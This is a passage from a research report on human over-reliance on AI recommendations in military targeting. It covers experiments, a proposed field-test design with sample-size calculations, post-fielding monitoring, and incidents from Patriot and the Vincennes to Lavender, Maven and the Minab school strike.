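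Answering before seeing the AI's advice also has risks. In a study of radiologists and cardiologists that Romeo and Conti cite, seeing the advice first improved accuracy but made people more likely to follow the AI's errors. Those who answered first sometimes stuck to their answer when the AI disagreed, and could become complacent when it agreed. The West Point cadets also answered first, which may partly explain why they so seldom followed wrong advice.

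### Training and exposure to errors

Training can make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high-school students to read either a short lesson on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, or only a general introduction. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of the puzzles.

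| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right advice rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in under-reliance was. The signal detection criterion, calculated from group averages, was about −0.5 without the full lesson and −0.15 with it, so the lesson made students less inclined to accept advice, whether correct or incorrect. Their ability to tell the two apart fell from about 0.7 to 0.4, though with so few students that could easily be chance.

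The students who read the full lesson also said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely. A course evaluation would have recorded this as a success.

Other trials had better results. Puppart and Aru cite one in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and another in which a warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. The warning described where the system was weak, which is probably more useful than a general lesson on AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also found that AI-literacy training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

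None of this evidence shows how long the benefits last. Puppart and Aru tested students straight after the lesson, and the 2026 trial leaves open whether its effect persists or carries over to other tasks. A targeting officer may use a recogniser months after the course, and by then the recogniser may have been right thousands of times.

Training in the task itself may work better than training about AI. Romeo and Conti report that health workers trained in wound care were less likely to agree with an AI's wrong diagnoses, though the study compared existing groups. In a small experiment on loan decisions, giving non-experts knowledge about lending also made them rely less on wrong predictions. The military equivalent would be teaching analysts to distinguish launchers from logging trucks.

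Showing people a system's errors can help, but the effect depends on when they see them. In another experiment in the review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated the system. The researchers therefore recommend guided training with examples of both strengths and weaknesses.

Having trainees correct the errors could increase their under-reliance. Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who redrew an object detector's boxes thought it less accurate, and trusted it less, than people who only marked its labels right or wrong. The detector's accuracy was the same for everyone. But the researchers measured opinions, so their result doesn't show that people would reject more correct labels.

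### The case for using remedies anyway

Designers and trainers can reasonably argue that training, explanations and warnings are practical, often help, and need not work perfectly to be worth having. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023), written by two serving American officers and a researcher, points to military aviation, where pilots learn through repeated training when to trust their instruments. It argues that operators should learn the limits of both the AI and their own judgement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling users in plain terms how a system is likely to perform, because few people can interpret a benchmark score.

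Officers also have far more at stake than someone solving mazes for 50 cents. The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make people check more carefully. Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, but Romeo and Conti conclude that risk does not significantly influence automation bias.

These are good reasons to use the remedies, but not to skip measuring reliance. Christianson and colleagues themselves urge armed forces to monitor how operators perform as well as how the AI performs. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations that appeared only when a user's trust was low. It added the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance so that an improvement in one could not hide a worsening in the other.

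### What a remedy shows without behavioural data

The earlier assurance case for the recogniser claimed that analysts catch most of its wrong labels, and had no evidence for this. A programme might try to fill the gap with documents about its remedies:

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sample explanations | officers can see reasons for a label | whether the reasons expose errors or make them more convincing |
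| Calibration results for confidence scores | the scores matched accuracy in the test | whether they hold at dusk, and whether officers use them |
| Screenshot of a warning | officers can see the warning | whether they still notice it after a month |
| Training records | officers completed the course | whether they catch more errors or just reject more labels |
| Commit-first log | officers entered an answer before seeing the label | whether they looked at the video first |

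These documents are still useful. For example, an assessor has some reason to expect less over-reliance when the task is hard and an explanation is quick to check. But that expectation comes from studies that used maze and meal tasks, and the assessor cannot use it to determine whether a particular crew accepts 15% or 60% of wrong labels.

The commit-first log comes closest to behavioural data, because it can record the officer's first answer, the AI's label and the final decision. If testers also know what each vehicle really was, they can calculate relative self-reliance from the log with little extra work.

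## Why can a field test miss over-reliance, and what design would detect it?

A field test can miss over-reliance because an accurate system gives the crew few wrong outputs to accept, and because crews often behave differently during a test. A better design would insert plausible wrong outputs, let officers reject them as easily as they could in service, and compare their decisions with those of officers working without the system.

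### What a field test hides

Test plans usually require the crew to use the system, because testers would otherwise learn little about it. But if the plan tells a targeting cell to work through the recogniser's list, testers cannot tell whether the officers would have chosen to rely on it.

Testers can still watch officers reject individual targets, but they will probably underestimate over-reliance if rejecting a target takes one click in the test and a written justification in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correcting took extra effort.

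The testers may also get a hand-picked crew, because a unit has good reason to send its best people to an important trial. Skill only partly protects a crew from over-reliance. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire about complacency, notes that researchers have observed complacency in both experts and novices.

Officers who know testers are watching probably check more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found more targets in a search task when a camera recorded them. Nobody knows how large this effect would be in a targeting cell.

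A short test can also end before operators form habits. In Bailey (2004), a doctoral dissertation titled *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures. Realistically high reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which kept worsening as they gained experience with the system.

The system can also change after the test. A software update can introduce errors that the officers have never seen, and some systems change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) examines agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little instruction. In one of its scenarios, the system retains its memory between shifts and gives the relieving officer a picture that mixes sensor observations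 with its own earlier inferences. The officer cannot tell them apart. Nothing prompts a new test, because the version number is the same as on the day of the first one.

### Too few errors to count

Suppose a recogniser is right 98% of the time. A trial with 100 recommendations would contain about two wrong ones on average, and would have a 13% chance of containing none. If there are two and the crew accepts one, its measured over-reliance rate is 50%, but one different decision would have made it 0% or 100%.

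The usual formula for the number of wrong outputs needed is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the expected over-reliance rate, E is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate near 20% to within 10 percentage points, testers need 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1², or about 62 wrong outputs. At 98% accuracy, that takes some 3,100 ordinary recommendations. The number falls quickly if a larger share of them are wrong:

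| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Recommendations needed for 62 wrong ones | Hours at 30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,100 | 103 |
| 5% | 1,240 | 41 |
| 10% | 620 | 21 |
| 50% | 124 | 4 |

The experiments with American and Australian cadets used wrong advice about half the time, which is one reason they could be so short.

These figures assume that every decision is independent, as if 62 officers each judged one wrong label. In practice each officer judges several, and a careless officer accepts more of them than a careful one. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of wrong labels each officer judges, and ρ measures how alike one officer's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different officers' decisions) to 1 (identical).

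If ρ is 0.2 and each officer sees five wrong outputs, the multiplier is 1.8, so the test needs 112 wrong outputs in total and 23 officers. If each officer sees ten, it needs 174 wrong outputs and 18 officers. A cell of six officers could never reach the same precision at this ρ, however many wrong outputs they saw, because each extra decision from the same person adds less information about officers in general.

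A perfect score also doesn't rule out over-reliance. If a crew rejects all 30 wrong outputs in a test, its true over-reliance rate could still be nearly 10%, because a crew that accepts one wrong output in ten has a 4% chance of rejecting all 30.

A test can show that a crew's true rate of accepting wrong outputs is below a limit only if the observed rate is well below it. Suppose the limit is 20% and the crew sees 60 wrong outputs, again treated as independent. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is under the limit, the crew can accept at most six of them. A crew whose true rate is 10% would accept more than six, and so fail, about four times in ten. Using more wrong outputs would reduce the chance of failing such a crew.

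### Seeded errors and how convincing they are

Testers can deliberately insert wrong outputs, called *seeded errors*, to see whether operators catch them, rather than wait for natural mistakes. The testers know the correct answer in each case and can choose the conditions, such as dusk or decoys. But the result depends largely on which errors they choose.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points, and 55% at four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A test programme could therefore get a reassuring result just by planting large errors, such as an animal labelled as a rocket launcher.

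The recogniser's real mistakes are a better source of test errors than invented ones. Testers could collect these mistakes from the independent test set and use a representative sample, including the hard ones. Invented errors are still useful for threats that are new to the recogniser, but testers should report those results separately.

The *EduPanel* experts often recognised that the AI's ratings were wrong but rarely changed their own. In a targeting test, an officer might likewise doubt a label and still approve the target. Testers therefore need to record both what the officer noticed and what reaches the commander.

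### How often the errors appear

People are more alert when errors are frequent. Much of the evidence comes from *visual search*, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

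*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change consistently. The shift in willingness was larger when target frequency dropped further. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Small studies appeared to exaggerate the effect, but it was too large for this to explain it entirely.

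Experiments with automation support the same conclusion, although catching a wrong label is not quite the same task as finding a gun in a suitcase. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people worked in a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions while software monitored for malfunctions. They were substantially worse at noticing the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

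*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a weaker result. People using the more transparent of two displays rejected wrong advice less often when the automation was more reliable, but reliability had no significant effect across both displays.

A test in which half the labels are wrong will therefore probably make officers look more careful than they are when using a recogniser that is right 98% of the time. Seeding can also train the officers during the test. Becker and colleagues inserted probes, extra trials with a known target followed by feedback, into a search for rare letters. Probes raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment, but in another they did not improve detection of a letter that never appeared in the probes. If every seeded error is a plywood launcher, officers may get better at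 spotting plywood without getting better at spotting logging trucks.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right strengthened the effect of rarity, probably because they kept seeing that targets were rare. Feedback given only on probes seems to weaken it, because it makes targets seem common. Officers in service rarely learn quickly whether a label was right, so a realistic test would give them no feedback until the end.

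The training effect can include more false alarms as well as better detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports both effects from bursts of frequent targets with feedback in an earlier set of experiments, but the probes in the letter experiments did not increase false alarms. Seeding also does not always help much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice.

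### Singh and Szajnfarber's proposal

*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) proposes that testers examine the *human-AI architecture*, which is how designers divide tasks between people and software and who can overrule whom. Two officers could use the same target recogniser and get different results if one must approve every target and the other may veto a target before the system acts.

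Singh and Szajnfarber built a simulation in which an uncrewed vehicle has to cross a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, and either a person or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear and picks the route. The AI is faster, but its performance varies more with the terrain. They compared human-only and AI-only baselines with several mixed architectures, measuring travel time, classification errors and the number of bombs the vehicle hit.

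The mixed architectures did not reliably fall between the two baselines. Changing only the person's role altered the results significantly, even when technical performance stayed the same. A seemingly harmless change, such as enlarging the map while keeping the same density of bombs, could change which architecture did better. A tester who knew only how well the officers and the recogniser performed separately could not safely predict how they would perform together.

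However, this simulation represents people as rules in a program. One simulated approver requires less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and 20% more after the vehicle hits a bomb. The researchers built over-reliance into the model, so it cannot show how often real officers accept a wrong label. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, describes such testbeds as a way to decide which architectures are worth testing with people. It also found that some architectures were sensitive to changes in trust, which suggests that those tests should concentrate on them.

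### A test plan for the recogniser

The plan below is original to this report, not an official procedure. Most of its elements come from published experiments, but their combination and the numbers are illustrative.

1. *Set the limits first.* Before the test, the programme states the highest over-reliance and under-reliance rates it will accept, for example 20% and 10%, and explains why.
2. *Recruit ordinary users.* Testers choose 48 officers by lot from the units that will receive the system. All of them take the standard course and use the recogniser for several weeks.
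3. *Form two groups at random.* Both see the same recorded scenes, but 24 officers have the recogniser's labels and 24 work without them.
4. *Make rejection realistic.* Rejecting a label takes the same clicks, forms and explanations to the commander as it would in service. In a separate session, officers can decide whether to use the recogniser at all.
5. *Plant plausible errors.* Each aided officer receives 250 recommendations, five of them wrong. The errors are of several kinds and appear at different points, some after more than 100 correct labels.
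6. *Include missed targets.* The recogniser stays silent about five more launchers in each officer's scenes.
7. *Keep a realistic tempo.* Officers handle 30 recommendations an hour along with their other duties, and some work at night.
8. *Record each decision.* The log shows whether the officer opened the video, how long the decision took, and what reached the commander.
9. *Retest after changes.* An update to the model, the screen or the officers' instructions triggers a new test, which can be smaller if the change is minor.

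The aided officers would see 120 wrong recommendations, enough for the precision calculated earlier if ρ is 0.2. To meet a 20% limit with 95% confidence, they could accept about 12 of these. The error rate stays at 2%, as in service, so the officers have no unusual reason for suspicion. The test can keep the rate this low because 24 officers each work one shift of just over eight hours. With fewer officers, testers would have to raise the error rate or lengthen the test, and either could change how carefully the officers check.

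The plan also limits under-reliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states that a test must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

The group without labels shows how many of the mistakes officers would have made anyway. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, an experiment on mine detection, used a similar comparison, with the same people working both with and without an automated target recogniser. One version of the recogniser raised six false alarms and missed 11 mines per 100 trials, while the other raised 12 false alarms and missed five. Both were right 83% of the time, so the researchers could vary the kind of error without changing the overall accuracy. A targeting test could copy this design, but with fewer targets, because mines were present in half of the trials, which is far too often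 for realistic drone footage.

Testers should analyze each officer's first seeded error separately, because nothing in the test has yet put that officer on guard. Bailey used a similar idea in an experiment with a single automation failure in three sessions. A test with 24 officers would produce only 24 first errors, too few to estimate the acceptance rate precisely. But if officers accepted 15 of the first errors and only a quarter of the later ones, testers would have good reason to suspect that the overall rate understated over-reliance.

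*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* offers a design for retesting. People classified vessels with automation that was right either 90% or 60% of the time for the first 40 decisions. Its accuracy then changed to 75% without announcement. Testers could likewise switch a crew to a less accurate version of the recogniser without telling them, and count how many decisions the officers make before they start checking more. If the Army normally announces updates, a second crew should be told about the switch, since the announcement may change how they behave.

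Even under this plan, officers would know that they were in a test and that nobody could die, so their over-reliance rate in service could well be higher.

### Monitoring after fielding

Once a system is in use, the easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that operators reject. It is nearly useless on its own. Compare two cells that each receive 1,000 recommendations:

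| | Cell with a good system | Cell with inattentive officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 20 | 20 |
| Right ones rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong ones accepted | 0 | 80 |

A fall in the override rate is equally ambiguous. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. They recommend recording when operators reject recommendations and why. The reasons help separate rejections that are evidence about the recogniser ("this is a truck") from those that are not ("no artillery available"). However, these records cover only the errors that somebody caught.

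To find errors that operators approved, a unit could have different analysts check a random sample of approved recommendations without seeing the original labels. If they find no errors in 300, the true error rate among approved recommendations is probably below 1%. That estimate assumes the analysts can recognize an error, which they often can't from one grainy video. The unit could wait for better imagery, but in a war it may never arrive.

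Logging how often operators check the AI's output gives quicker results. If officers opened the video for 70% of targets in March and 15% in June, something has changed, even if nobody knows how many errors got through. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, favours such passive data collection because it does not disturb the operator. The programme has to plan for this logging early. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) notes that recording equipment adds to a machine's size, weight and power needs but provides valuable information throughout development and use.

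Airports go further and test screeners with fake threats during routine work. Becker and colleagues describe *Threat Image Projection*, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must attend remedial training.

Inserting fictitious threats into live work, as baggage screening does, would be dangerous in a targeting cell. Nobody is hurt if a screener misses a fictitious gun, but if an officer accepts a fictitious launcher, someone could fire at it. A regular drill using recorded scenes on the same screens, with no connection to a weapon, would be safer, though it would lose some of the surprise.

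Commanders should also avoid setting a target override rate. An officer required to reject at least 5% of recommendations could meet the target by rejecting 5% at random, and nearly as many errors would get through as before.

Even good monitoring data go out of date. Richard and colleagues suggest defining conditions under which evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the recogniser, a new type of decoy or a sharp drop in video checks could invalidate the old test, even if the software had not changed.

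### Cost, scarce officers and delay

The main test would need 48 officers for one shift each, or about 400 officer-hours, plus their weeks of practice with the system. Preparing thousands of scenes and establishing what every vehicle in them really is would probably take more work. Some of that work overlaps with building the independent test set, and the testers can reuse the scenes after a system update if they keep them secret.

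Recruiting enough officers may be harder than funding the test. A specialised unit might have only a dozen, all of whom are needed elsewhere. Each could work with the labels on half of the scenes and without them on the other half, so no second group is needed. The result would be less precise, so the programme should report the range of plausible rates as well as the average. Simulation can reduce the number of designs to test, but the remaining designs must still be tested with officers.

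Delay is also a fair objection. One compromise is to field the system for a restricted task, such as suggesting where analysts should look, and to test those analysts within the first months. They would have the advantage of real experience with the system by then, but units may have come to depend on it, and nobody may want to hear a bad result.

The full plan, with 48 officers and a night shift, would be excessive for some systems, such as a tool that sorts maintenance photographs. The effort makes more sense where a wrong output can lead to a strike and the person approving it is the last check.

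### Should team performance alone decide?

A more basic objection is that over-reliance does not matter if the team does better with the system than without it. If officers using the recogniser strike fewer trucks and find more launchers, it would be perverse to reject the system because they rarely catch its mistakes, especially if it makes few. ARLIS's workshop report similarly argues for evaluating the person and the machine as one system, in the setting where they will work.

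This objection is largely right about the decision to field a system. An over-reliance rate does not show whether the alternative is worse, which is why the plan includes a group without labels. But team performance measured in a test applies only to the conditions of that test. Suppose two crews use a recogniser with 98% accuracy, and one accepts 80% of wrong labels while the other accepts 20%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 would be wrong. The first crew would accept 16 of them and the second would accept four, a difference that a field test could easily miss.

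Now an enemy deploys decoys, and accuracy falls to 60%. If the crews' habits stay the same, they would accept 320 and 80 errors respectively. Both might become more suspicious as the errors accumulate, but a test of team performance in good conditions would not show how soon. A programme that measures only team performance would have to repeat the test in every condition the enemy might create. If it knows the over-reliance rate, it can estimate beforehand how badly a drop in accuracy would hurt each crew and decide at what point the crew should stop using the system.

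## What do incidents in war show about over-reliance and prior testing?

Incidents in war show that trained crews can fail to catch a system's wrong output and kill people as a result, sometimes because of a weakness that earlier exercises had exposed. The best evidence comes from 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after mistaking them for missiles. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct data. The evidence on recent AI systems is much weaker. Most claims about Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System come from unnamed people, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran.

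### Patriot and two false missiles

Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can launch interceptors either automatically or when an operator approves. The crew sees the computer's output as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. The system also sends each aircraft a coded query, called IFF (identification, friend or foe), which friendly aircraft should answer with a coded reply.

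On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning from Iraq. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query, probably because its IFF equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen.

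The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The board also identified several contributing factors that predated the engagement:

- *Classification*: the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- *Training*: the crew had practised recognising generic threats, not identifying false alarms.
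- *Isolation*: the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. Firing was an error of commission, but automation bias may not explain much of it, because even a crew that doubted the icon would have had very little to check it against.

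On 2 April a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy Hornet as a ballistic missile, and interceptors killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a commander ordering the launchers to "ready" without ordering them to fire, but the launchers fired because they were in automatic mode. If this account is right, the crew relied on the system earlier, when they left the launchers in that mode, rather than by approving a wrong recommendation in the final seconds. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter's pilot bombed the radar.

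The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It called Patriot a "substantial success" in the war but found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". According to SpaceNews, the board's summary recommended giving operators a greater role in choosing targets.

A largely automatic protocol suits a heavy missile attack. In 2003, however, Patriot shot down only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. If the software had misclassified one in 10,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would have reported four false missiles over 40,000 flights, and almost a third of its 13 missile reports would have been wrong. The same software would look much more precise in a test with many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

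The board found that the IFF system performed poorly, which was "not exactly a surprise" because it had done so in many training exercises. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's puzzlement that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. More testing of the equipment would not have helped much if nobody acted on the results. The crews also lacked practice with false alarms, which an accurate count of IFF failures would not have revealed.

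At a general's request, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reviewed the human side of the shootdowns to complement the official inquiry. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, later argued in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Patriot operators could formally overrule the software, but they needed the time, information and skill to do so.

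Patriot had also failed in the opposite way in February 1991, when a battery in Saudi Arabia did not engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software, explains that long continuous operation had made the system's tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Tests would have missed the problem if they assumed regular restarts.

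### Vincennes and the correct data

The official American investigation of the Vincennes incident, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found nearly the opposite of P. W. Singer's account, in which the crew trusted the ship's computer over hard data showing that an approaching aircraft was not a fighter. Singer is among the writers who treat the incident as an early case of automation bias.

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. He fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

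Fogarty's team concluded that stress and fixation on an expected attack had probably led crew members to unconsciously distort the data. The team thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. According to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a later *Newsweek* investigation also blamed overwhelmed personnel.

The popular account, in which the crew simply disregarded a machine that was right, is a little oversimplified because it leaves out how the equipment was operated and how it displayed altitude. One operator reported a military code, which investigators thought may have come from an aircraft on the ground because the operator had not moved the equipment's range setting to follow the airliner. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers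 to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The investigators recommended looking at ways to show this directly.

The equipment worked as designed, but the design made it easy for a frightened crew to get a simple fact wrong. *Machine Failing* traces the Vincennes accident, among others, to poor contact between users and software developers. A test of Aegis's tracking accuracy could not have found this design problem. Testers would have needed a crew under attack, an airliner the crew expected to be hostile, and a record of what people told the captain.

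This case is also a reason to measure more than over-reliance, because a crew that rejected every wrong label in a test could still misread a correct one when it contradicted what they expected.

### Two services, two ways of using automation

CSET's 2024 study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. Both systems can track and engage threats with a high degree of automation. The Army relied more on Patriot's automatic operation, while the Navy put more emphasis on human control and on certifying its crews.

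CSET concludes that an organisation can build automation bias into its training, doctrine and certification, and that efforts to reduce it can succeed without ruling out accidents. The first conclusion fits the Defense Science Board's finding about how the Army trained its operators. If a service teaches crews to follow the software, a high over-reliance rate partly measures the effect of that training.

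The comparison doesn't show how much the Navy's approach reduces over-reliance, because the two services face different threats and have fired at few real targets. The Vincennes was also an Aegis ship, although the Navy revised its training after that incident. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train similar crews differently on the same system and show them the same errors.

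### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military has used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings as targets, and another called Lavender that deals with people. Almost everything public about how officers used Lavender comes from their own accounts. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*. They made these claims about the first weeks of the war in Gaza:

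- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.
- Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were right, after which commanders approved wide use of the list.
- Commanders allowed strikes expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

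The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts are partly compatible. Software can combine records and score each name without anyone calling the result a list of approved targets, and a rule requiring an independent check does not show how long the checks took. In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported the military's position that an officer signs off on every recommendation and that its tools have made targeting more accurate. This contradicts the officers' overall account, but an officer can sign off without looking for errors. The experiments with Israeli personnel, which found no automation bias, also count against the idea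 that officers simply defer to machines, but the participants were answering a survey and did not have thousands of names waiting for review.

The error rate is also less certain than it sounds. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 10 to 20%, up to twice the figure that Abraham's sources gave. Any such figure depends on who counts as a militant, and a broad definition would make the same list look more accurate.

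If the officers' account is right, commanders knew about the errors and decided to accept them, so much of what happened was not automation bias. If the claimed figures are accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. Checking each name for 20 seconds would take about 206 officer-hours, compared with almost 6,200 at ten minutes each. A commander who chose the shorter check would also be choosing to let most of the errors through, because confirming that someone is a man doesn't show whether he is a militant.

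An officer might follow such an order while doubting half the names. A course on automation bias would not help, and commanders would need to change the order instead. Automation bias would be a better explanation if officers had ten minutes and a good file for each name but stopped reading the files because the system was usually right. An over-reliance rate would look the same in both cases, so testers also need to record the orders and the time available.

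The sample check tested only the list, not how many of its wrong names officers would catch. The stated goal for Gospel raises a similar problem. In 2023 the Israeli military's website described that goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. Neither a complete match nor a low override rate would show whether the person was still checking.

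### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes, grew out of a programme to find objects in drone video. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users can now plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

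The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials acknowledged that Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). O'Connor reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The contribution of Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, is less clear. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two descriptions may refer to the same work. The difference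 matters mainly if officers investigated each point of interest before calling it a target.

The pace alone does not show how carefully people checked each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. One team reviewing them in sequence would have no time to investigate, but 50 teams working in parallel could spend 72 minutes on each. Staff may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

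Little is public about Maven's evaluation. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These numbers are old and concern object recognition, so they are a poor guide to the system that Central Command used in 2026. They also don't measure how well analysts did with Maven's help.

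The Pentagon appears to have published no over-reliance rate for Maven's users. Its main manual for testing AI does not cover generative models, and its January strategy requires officials to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has added suppliers without adding enough people and equipment to evaluate their models. Maven has so many users that it should easily count as a major system under the assessment framework Congress has ordered, but those assessments are not due until 2028.

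An earlier strike shows why Maven's accuracy is not enough. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said all three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

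If the men were civilians, Maven still correctly detected a vehicle on the road, which would be a true positive in a confusion matrix. The fatal mistake would have been inferring that the people inside were hostile, which a test of vehicle detection does not cover.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts were higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

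The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images showing that the building was once inside the base's perimeter but had been walled off from it by 2016. The military was apparently still using the old description of the building as part of the base a decade later.

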